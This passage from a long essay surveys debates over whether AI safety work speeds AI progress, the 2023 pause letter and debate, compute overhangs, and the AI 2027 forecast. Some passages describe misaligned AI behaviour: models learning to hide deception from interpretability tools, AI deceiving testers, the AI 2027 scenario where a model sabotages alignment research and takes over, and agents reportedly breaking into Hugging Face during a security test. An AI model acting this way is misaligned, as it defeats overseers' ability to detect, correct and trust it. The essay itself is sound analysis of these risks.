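Christiano himself made the more damaging concession that alignment researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something more useful with the small models then available. He had wanted RLHF as a foundation for methods such as debate between AI systems, but those methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Developers of all the major chatbots have since adopted RLHF or something close to it. This supports his view that they would have wanted it eventually, but it doesn't show how long they would have taken to develop it on their own.

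### Whether to publish findings about how models work

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They hope to detect when a model is deceiving people, but a developer who understands a model better may also find ways to improve it. In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether researchers should keep some findings private. They knew of two papers on improving language models that had drawn on Anthropic's research into "induction heads", parts of a model that notice a repeated pattern and continue it. They found little other evidence that interpretability had advanced capabilities, and suspected this was because it did not yet work well enough to be much use for anything, including alignment.

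Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first. The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much this mattered. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that choosing good projects was more important than deciding what to publish, and that newcomers worried far too much about causing harm. Stephen Casper thought that people should often avoid work that was too risky to publish, and noted that RLHF was having a much larger effect on the world.

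Nate Soares of MIRI supported interpretability but expected it to advance capabilities seriously before it produced enough understanding to save anyone. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he proposed a network of researchers who would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to make models more capable. One reader objected that interpretability tools, like early cars, would improve only through thousands of small changes by the people using them. The reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if every developer could by then easily look inside their models.

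Whether to publish safety research or keep it secret depends on what kind of progress alignment needs. A small group could find a single deep insight in private, but good software for inspecting models needs many users. Secrecy is also a poor substitute for choosing different work, because a finding that helps its discoverers build better models is dangerous even if they never publish it.

Some researchers now want to use interpretability to improve models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a researcher at Stanford, credits close study of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate words to each other, with many fundamental improvements, and calls for more research that uses analysis to make models better. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire announced a plan to use knowledge of models' inner workings to guide what they learn, and compared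 current training methods to buying an astronomically expensive lottery ticket. Goodfire had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two of the company's leaders.

Goodfire presents this as a way to give models human values, and it might work. But Hobbhahn and Chan warned in 2023 that developers might train models against the tools meant to detect deception. A model could then learn to hide its deception from those tools instead of becoming honest, and people would lose a way to check it.

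### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI measures AI progress, including how much computing power developers use and how well their models perform. Many people who worry about AI rely on its figures, and so do people who want AI to advance faster. A reader of its 2022 launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, worried that Epoch's work might get people excited about building larger models.

In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved about 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%, and Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the project. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most thought only Epoch would use them, according to a LessWrong post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting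 record with o3*.

In January 2025, Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the problems and most of the solutions, but Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Epoch could publish results for any company's model, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI was funding the work. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

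That promise did not address the critics' main worry. A company can compare many small experimental models on a hard test, keep the changes that raise the score and repeat, all without training on the problems. Some contributors might have thought they were helping to detect dangerous abilities, when they were also giving OpenAI a private way to measure its experiments. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it used FrontierMath for this. One defender thought that informing the public about AI progress was worth a small speed-up, but agreed that Epoch had been wrong to keep the arrangement quiet.

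The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This lower figure does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had used more computing power for its December result, but the difference shows why independent tests are useful. OpenAI has since paid Epoch for even harder problems, and Epoch promised to tell future contributors about company funding and access before they start work.

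### Mechanize

Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced a company called Mechanize on 17 April 2025. They planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could practise jobs by trial and error. Reinforcement learning would reward an agent for finishing a task, much as RLHF rewards a chatbot for a good answer.

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil said they wanted to automate all work "as soon as possible". They pointed out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and argued that full automation could bring explosive growth and much higher living standards. Barnett also expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary jobs, whereas companies such as Anthropic talked about "geniuses in a data center". The founders were acting on their beliefs, since they had publicly doubted the usual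 arguments about AI takeover for some time.

Many people who worry about AI were furious. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Others suspected that Epoch's research had fed into capabilities work all along. On the Effective Altruism Forum, people asked whether donors who cared about safety would have funded Epoch if they had known where its staff would go. Epoch had raised money on the forum in 2023 and was still recruiting there in December 2024. Some members replied that Epoch had set out to understand AI, not to make it safer, and that critics had assumed, without checking, that its staff shared their views.

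Epoch publicly wished the founders luck. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said its staff held a range of opinions and that people could use its research whatever they thought about AI. He had started Epoch partly to learn about the risks but had become more sceptical of them. On balance, he supported faster development. He would not delay AI by a century even if that cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. This is close to the person-affecting reasoning in Bostrom's 2026 models, with extra weight for friends and family. Several forum members thought someone with Sevilla's influence should not give extra weight to people close to him.

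Mechanize is now one of many suppliers of training environments. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that it was offering engineers $500,000 salaries and, according to two unnamed sources, was already working with Anthropic. In July 2026, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million for similar work, partly from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). The same week, Mercor bought Deeptune, another such company (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). With so many competitors, Mechanize probably makes little difference to how soon AI can do most jobs. Epoch remains a leading source of figures on AI progress, despite predictions in early 2025 that people would stop trusting it.

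### Safety gained per month of speed-up

These disputes suggest a test for research that advances both safety and capabilities. It compares how much the work improves safety with how many months it brings AGI forward, and takes into account whether someone else would soon have done the same work.

Suppose a project lowers the risk of catastrophe by *s* percentage points but brings AGI forward by *t* months, and each lost month adds *v* percentage points of risk. The project makes the world safer if *s* is greater than *vt*. Marta, who campaigns for a pause, thinks ten years of research would lower the risk from 20% to 10%, so for her *v* is 10/120, or about 0.08 points a month.

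In an example with made-up numbers, a safety researcher named Ana is considering a method that would train AI agents to report their own mistakes. She expects it to lower the risk by 0.1 points, but it would also make the agents more useful to companies and bring AGI two months sooner. That is a 0.05-point reduction in risk per month of speed-up, so by Marta's standard Ana should not develop the method.

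Now suppose that if Ana did nothing, a company would soon develop a commercial version without the parts that make it useful for safety. Ana would then be responsible for only half a month of the speed-up but still for all 0.1 points of safety. That is 0.2 points per month, so she should go ahead. If the company would soon have developed the safety parts too, Ana might add only 0.02 points, or 0.04 per month, and the project would fail the test again. The fact that someone else would have done the work therefore strengthens the case for a project only if that person would have produced a larger share of the speed-up than of the safety.

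Christiano thinks his work shortened timelines by a few days, which by Marta's standard added about 0.01 points of risk, and the work probably reduced risk by at least that much. Habryka's figures imply an increase of roughly 0.08 to 0.15 points for RLHF as a whole, which is harder to justify if the safety research that depended on RLHF had to wait for larger models anyway. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so the test is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

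Mechanize's founders and their critics disagree about *v*. Barnett and Besiroglu think faster automation is good, so they count a month of speed-up as a benefit and don't need safety research to justify their company. Critics who think every lost month is dangerous believe the company adds risk and offers nothing in return. Competitors make the harm smaller but cannot turn it into a benefit.

### Using AI to do alignment research

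Many safety researchers now hope that AI will do much of their work. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in May 2024. Automating alignment research has since become a common reason for wanting more capable models. If alignment needs decades of human research and AGI is only a few years away, researchers may need AI that works much faster than they do. A similar argument holds that people worried about AI should join AI companies because the companies have the best models.

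However, the same models could automate capabilities research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. One said that a model that is really good at coding is almost good enough to do machine-learning research. The 25 were among 182 people invited, and those who take the subject seriously may have been more willing to talk.

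If AI makes alignment and capabilities research both ten times faster, it doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose alignment needs 20 more years of work at today's pace and AGI needs ten. After the speed-up, alignment needs two years and AGI one, so AGI still comes first, and governments have much less time to react. For alignment to come first, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as capabilities research.

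Capabilities research may well be easier to automate than alignment research. An AI agent can try thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that raise a test score, but no score reliably shows whether a model would stay honest when it could get away with lying. Supporters of automation can answer that a developer decides what its AI agents work on. A company that assigned 90% of them to alignment could shift the balance of research considerably toward alignment, at least while it was far enough ahead of its competitors to do so.

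Outside researchers may not be able to make up for safety work that an AI company chooses not to do. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. Some thought companies would earn more by using scarce computing power for their own research than by selling it. If companies did keep these models to themselves, alignment researchers at universities and nonprofits would have to work with weaker models than the companies' own researchers use.

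## The argument over slowing AI in 2022 and 2023

Safety researchers had argued for years about whether their own work sped up AI, but until 2022 few of them proposed slowing AI development in general. Many thought a campaign against it would fail or hurt the wrong companies. By the end of 2023, tens of thousands of people had signed a letter asking for a pause, and researchers who agreed that AI was dangerous were arguing in public about whether a pause would help.

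### The "fossil fuel community"

In August 2022, Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular with rationalists and effective altruists, tried to explain the reluctance to slow AI in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. AI already resembled this community, since two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people who worried about AI had founded the leading companies.

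Alexander mainly worried that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that could be shamed. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic employed safety researchers and listened to them. If those three slowed down, less careful companies would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather get superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. Government regulation could slow both, but it would not bind China, which might then build superintelligence in 2048. Alexander made up these dates and admitted that the answer depended on them. If a campaign delayed superintelligence from 2030 to 2060, alignment research might advance so far in the extra thirty years that even sceptical companies would use it.

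He also thought safety researchers had a valuable alliance with the companies, which paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or mildly friendly towards safety work. If the safety movement tried to stop AI research, those researchers might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Alexander did not rule out slowing AI. He imagined a coalition of trade unions, civil libertarians, conservatives who dislike technology, and people worried about unfair algorithms. He also imagined rules that would let only three big companies research AGI, and only slowly, which would greatly benefit those companies. He thought a deal with China sounded extremely hard. When he told AI policy experts this, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point.

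His argument about careful companies applies to pressure on only some developers. Anthropic relied on it in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. The argument does not count against a rule that binds every developer, so it matters a great deal whether such a rule is possible.

### Katja Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people had dismissed the idea without much thought. Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, described a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She also noticed a double standard among people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of humans. She tentatively favoured slowing AI, but mainly wanted people to consider it.

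Many people told Grace that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. She answered with a list of technologies held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have avoided cloning people without a treaty, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Economic pressure can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

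These cases show that people often pass up economic gains. They are weaker evidence about AI, because companies and armies can benefit from each improvement along the way, whereas a country gains little from its first human clone. The list also does not refute Bostrom's conjecture, which is about what humanity eventually builds. But someone who wants ten more years for alignment research needs only a delay, and Grace's examples include several delays longer than that.

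Grace thought slowing AI could mean many ordinary things, but that the word "slowing" made people think of terrorism or world government. A scientist could turn down a job in capabilities research, and a funder could move money from building larger models to understanding existing ones. Companies could agree in advance on the conditions under which they would stop. Governments could restrict the supply of chips. A journal could record who made a discovery and delay publishing it, as physicists arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from Germany. Some of these measures would slow AI in general, while others would stop one kind of work until people knew it was safe.

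Grace argued that coordination could also be ordinary, pointing out that the whole world manages not to eat sand because hardly anyone wants to. If building a certain AI would kill its builder, spreading that information might be enough to stop most people from building it. She also answered the objection that a huge effort might delay AI by only a year or two, saying that each extra year gives the world eight billion person-years in which to improve its chances.

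### When racing makes sense

The usual reply to Grace was that if one country slowed down, another would build the dangerous AI first. Grace examined this with a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to build. A country that builds loses one unit, but if it builds alone, it takes ten units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other country does.

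She then added a 50% chance that if anybody builds, both countries lose everything they have, which is ten units each. These are the average results for one of the countries:

| | The other builds | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Wait | −10 | 0 |

A country that expects its rival to build should also build, because it loses six units by building and ten by waiting. If it expects its rival to wait, it should wait too. Two governments that trust each other will therefore both wait, and two that do not will both build, although both would be better off waiting.

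With these payoffs, each country should build whatever its rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. Between those thresholds, it should do the same as its rival. But these payoffs make extinction no worse than losing ten units to a rival. If extinction is instead a loss of 100 units for each country, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. Marta and Tom, who both put the risk at 20%, would then agree that each country should wait if it could be sure the other was waiting, but they would still disagree about whether it could be sure.

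Grace also built a more detailed model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one case, the rival does no safety work. The other developer should still put all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival and makes the rival's AI much safer. This result depends on the rival using the research. Grace did not think highly of her models, but she used them to show that the case for racing is far from obvious.

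### Wanting the same future

Grace suspected that people also had personal reasons for not wanting to slow AI. Some hoped to live long enough to enjoy the benefits it could bring, including much longer lives. A delay might make very little difference to later generations, but people alive today could die just before the benefits arrived. Bostrom later made this a formal argument for speed, but Grace treated it as a temptation that could bias people's judgement. She added that specialised AI might advance medicine without AGI. She suspected that others found creating minds too interesting to give up or hated to sound like Luddites, and that many disliked obstructing other people's projects.

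Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger gave a simpler explanation in AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He argued that AI safety and capabilities researchers want the same future, unlike oil companies and most environmentalists. Both groups of researchers think that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be. Heninger compared safety researchers to environmentalists who try to make coal cleaner or stop pipelines from leaking. He wanted more people to follow the example of renewable energy advocates by trying to cure diseases or settle space directly, instead of building an AGI to do it.

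This helps explain why researchers were slow to think of AI companies as opponents, but it does not predict what they did next. MIRI fits Heninger's description, since it believes that a future without superintelligence would be a tragedy, yet it campaigns for a ban.

### The overhang argument

Some researchers opposed slowing AI because they thought it would make AI more dangerous. Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power. They argued that manufacturers would go on making more and better chips during a pause in training, so when the pause ended, a developer could train a model far larger than any before it. People would have had no chance to find and fix problems in the models that would otherwise have come in between. If such a sudden jump were dangerous enough, the pause would do more harm than good.

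Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, made a version of this argument in reply to Grace. He thought that both better algorithms and better chips would accumulate, making it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. He also shared Alexander's fear that efforts to slow AI would mostly penalise careful developers.

Sam Altman used the idea to argue for building AGI soon. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which he wrote in February 2023, favoured a gradual transition to a world with AGI over a sudden one. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that the safest combination was short timelines and a slow "takeoff", meaning gradual progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. He reasoned that there would be "less of a compute overhang" if AGI came soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as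 the safest path to AGI*, by Hadshar and Lintz, made a similar case but added a condition that Altman left out, that the safety gained from gradual progress has to be greater than the safety lost by having less time.

Suppose the computing power available to developers doubles every year, and they use all of it to train one new model each year. Without a pause, the next three models use 2, 4 and 8 times as much as today's best. If governments halt training for three years while chip production continues, the first model after the pause can use 8 times as much as the last one before it. A six-month pause would allow a jump of only about 40%. The ten-year pause Marta wants would allow a jump of 1,024 times, though chip production would be unlikely to keep doubling for that long if its biggest customers could not train new models.

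Governments could prevent the eightfold jump by limiting chip production during the pause or by lifting the pause gradually. If they let the largest permitted training run double every six months after the three-year pause, developers would catch up with the available computing power in another three years. Belrose, who argued against a pause, doubted that politicians would carry out such a careful plan.

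The example also shows a limit to the argument, because the model that uses eight times as much computing power comes no sooner than it would have without the pause. People lose the chance to learn from two intermediate models, but they have three years without more dangerous ones. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much alignment researchers need stronger models to study. Algorithms make this harder to judge, because researchers may discover fewer of them when they cannot test ideas on large models, but any they do discover could make the jump larger than the chips alone would allow.

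Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* listed the wish to avoid overhangs among "dangerous arguments" for speeding up AI. Conjecture, an AI company in London, was replying partly to Paul Christiano, who had used the argument to defend his work on RLHF. It warned that AI progress builds on itself, so a small push now could make dangerous AI arrive much sooner. It added that the effects would add up quickly if every alignment researcher excused a small push this way.

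Altman's conduct has weakened his version of the argument. *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* pointed out that somebody worried about too much computing power should not be raising money to make more chips. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. This inconsistency is a good reason to doubt that concern about an overhang explains Altman's hurry, but overhangs remain a serious problem for any long pause that does not limit chip production.

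### Two public statements

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and to do so publicly and verifiably. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly, and on developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company that month.

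People refused to sign for different reasons. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, and his *TIME* article appeared a week later. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with its premise. Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks, thought a pause was unrealistic.

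No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, took a different approach on 30 May. In a one-sentence statement, it declared that the world should make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it should with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The statement did not call for a slowdown, so people could sign it whether they wanted to stop AI development or lead it. The signatures showed that fear of extinction was no longer a fringe opinion, but the statement included no policy proposals for governments.

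Governments began to respond. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. It is hard to tell how much the two statements contributed to this, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed politicians.

### Harms that had already happened

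The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter within days. They said it focused on imaginary powerful minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with synthetic text and images. They blamed longtermism for these priorities. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for AI-generated media, but wanted governments to make companies disclose how they built their systems and take responsibility for the results.

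The complaint that present harms were ignored is only partly fair to the pause letter, which asked whether machines should be allowed to spread propaganda and take over people's jobs. It fits the extinction statement much better, since that mentioned no present harm. Neither omission is evidence of how likely extinction is. The critics' more important claim was that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. That can happen, but it doesn't have to, since the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both software that screens job applicants and the most capable general models.

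The quarrel made it harder to form the coalition Alexander had hoped for, in which people worried about unfair algorithms would help to slow AI. Many of them wanted to restrain the companies, but not alongside people whose warnings, in their view, made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were.

### The pause debate

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous. Scott Alexander sorted their positions in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* and found that nobody would defend a six-month pause, though many of them had signed the letter calling for one. Most people thought companies would need longer than six months to prepare their next big models anyway. Participants had signed to show general support for doing something.

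One group preferred what Alexander called a "surgical" pause, which would come just before AI became dangerous and last only as long as the leading developers could stay ahead. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for almost two years. Researchers would then have the best models to study, and a single leading company could pause without anyone else's agreement. Bostrom's preferred pause and Anthropic's current promise both follow this logic. But people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how far ahead they are.

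David Manheim, who works on AI policy, wanted a halt until governments had set up a regulator to examine new models, as the US Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. Alexander thought regulators usually err by blocking too much, which might be what AI needs. He cited American nuclear power, saying the regulator had permitted hardly any new plants since 1975 and there had been no major accident, but he overlooked the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A regulator can be slow and expensive and still miss a serious danger, and an AI might deliberately deceive the people testing it.

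MIRI's Rob Bensinger defended a total stop for that reason. Alexander thought a stop might provide a few more decades, but that better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on laptops.

Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies language models, opposed a pause most strongly. She predicted that careless researchers would join labs in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, that companies would exploit loopholes, and that the decision to end the pause would become a political fight with little connection to safety. She also thought alignment was going fairly well and that researchers needed advanced models to make progress. In her view, much of the theory written before such models existed had misled the field. Others answered that a chatbot's good behaviour proves little, because a system with different goals might also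 behave well while people had power over it. The alignment researchers Alexander asked told him they already had plenty to work on with GPT-4, although he had spoken to only a handful.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, worried that a temporary pause might never end. He cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as a moratorium that became permanent. He thought that unless countries used increasingly harsh measures to keep everyone from training AI, the pause would collapse and release a large overhang. Alexander thought treaties were more likely to fail than to lead to tyranny, but did not dismiss the danger of a permanent halt. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would end in disaster or severe decline within 100 years at more than 50%. He was open to a carefully timed pause or a regulatory one.

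Given those two figures, a ten-year pause could still be slightly better than building AI quickly. If the pause lowered the AI risk from 20% to 10%, as Marta expects, and the other dangers built up steadily, they would add about seven percentage points of risk over those ten years. Alexander expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, which strengthens the case for a short delay.

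Manheim concluded that opponents of a pause often attacked something different from what its supporters proposed. He also thought most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment to succeed opposed a pause, and most who expected it to fail said evidence that particular systems were safe could change their minds.

### The same arguments in 2026

Some of that evidence has since gone against the optimists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a change of mood after the break-in among researchers who had sounded optimistic a few months earlier, and calls a pause or slowdown "pretty likely". Its author supported a pause but became warier of one after talking to a contributor to the research group Anima Labs.

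Belrose's argument about research is somewhat weaker now, because a pause today would leave researchers with far more to study than a pause in 2023 would have. They would have agents that can break into another company's systems, rather than GPT-4. Alexander's fear of alienating the companies has also faded, since several of their chief executives have asked for a slowdown.

Competition with China is still the most common objection to a pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, Scott Alexander imagined a supporter who keeps proposing a pause that both countries could verify, and an opponent who keeps replying that America must not pause alone. Alexander wrote that almost nobody wants a one-sided pause, and quoted Yudkowsky, David Krueger and the group PauseAI to support this claim. One exception is Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who has written that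 she personally thinks even a one-sided pause would be safer than none.

Alexander's readers raised a better objection in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. If a treaty stopped training but not chip production, China could use the pause to catch up in chips and then break the treaty when it was at much less of a disadvantage. This is the overhang argument applied to two rivals. Another reader replied that China had more reason to agree then, while it was behind, than it would have two years later.

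Even a treaty that both countries wanted would need a way to end. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, asked in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) what test the two countries would have to meet before resuming AI development, and what would happen if only one thought they had met it. He also asked whether America would have to stop its investors from funding data centres in other countries, or take away AI researchers' passports. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to include nearly every country, which would address some of these problems, but its suggested conditions for ending the halt still rely on experts agreeing.

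In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, an approach that the 2023 debate barely considered. Anton Leicht calls the bill bad policy and worse politics in *Press Play To Continue*. By limiting computing power itself, the bill would reduce the overhang inside the United States. But unless China stopped building too, it would amount to the one-sided pause that most campaigners say they do not want.

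## AI 2027 and how timelines shape a stance

How much a pause would achieve depends partly on when AGI would arrive without one. The best-known case for a very early arrival is *AI 2027*, a story in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined an American company building superintelligence by the end of 2027, with two possible endings. They have since changed their dates several times, in both directions, but still want AI development to slow down.

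### How the authors built the forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left his governance job at OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports that he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, which put millions of dollars' worth of his shares at risk. In a 2021 scenario of the next five years, he had foreseen training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, who made the prose livelier.

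The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they chose a detailed story because it gives people specific claims to examine, even though a vague forecast is more likely to be true.

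For the period up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One was METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. AI 2027 forecasts the arrival in March 2027 of a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding job at an AI company faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer.

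From then on, AI does most of the work of improving AI. *AI 2027* estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone, then shortens that time to account for AI's help. In the story, algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI in early 2026, 4 times as fast in March 2027 and 50 times as fast that September, when a year's progress takes about a week. Superintelligence arrives that December.

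The two endings diverge in the autumn of 2027, after the company's staff find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research. A Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins the trust of officials. American and Chinese AIs then arrange a sham peace, and in 2030 the system they jointly created kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not endorse everything people do in that ending.

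*AI 2027* states that its goal is accuracy and that it is also meant to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading. It offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

### The main criticism of the model

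In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the calculations behind the date for the superhuman coder. The main target was an assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. Then *n* doublings take

40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which never exceeds 40 months, however large *n* is. Ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35. Requiring AI to handle tasks a thousand times longer therefore delays the forecast by only nine months, whereas with a steady four-month doubling time it would add 40. A model like this gives an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today, and the authors had only a few years of data to support the curve.

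Titotal also noticed that a graph the authors had publicised did not match their model. The authors apologised and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. In July they corrected the model, which moved its median date back by about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, now says the extent of disagreement about the curve's shape is one of the method's "huge weaknesses". It adds that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

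### How the dates moved

Many readers thought the authors were confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but each thought AGI would probably come later. One of them explained in the comments on *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. By the time it changed to 2028, they had a nearly finished draft that would have taken a lot of work to rewrite.

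The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
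| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat, but they exaggerated the change by comparing the year the forecasters had previously considered most likely with their new medians. The medians also give little indication of how uncertain the forecasters are. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive between 2027 and some time after 2050.

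In April 2026 the forecast dates moved closer again. The milestone was now an "Automated Coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August their forecasts shortened slightly again. Brendan Halstead, who had joined them, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

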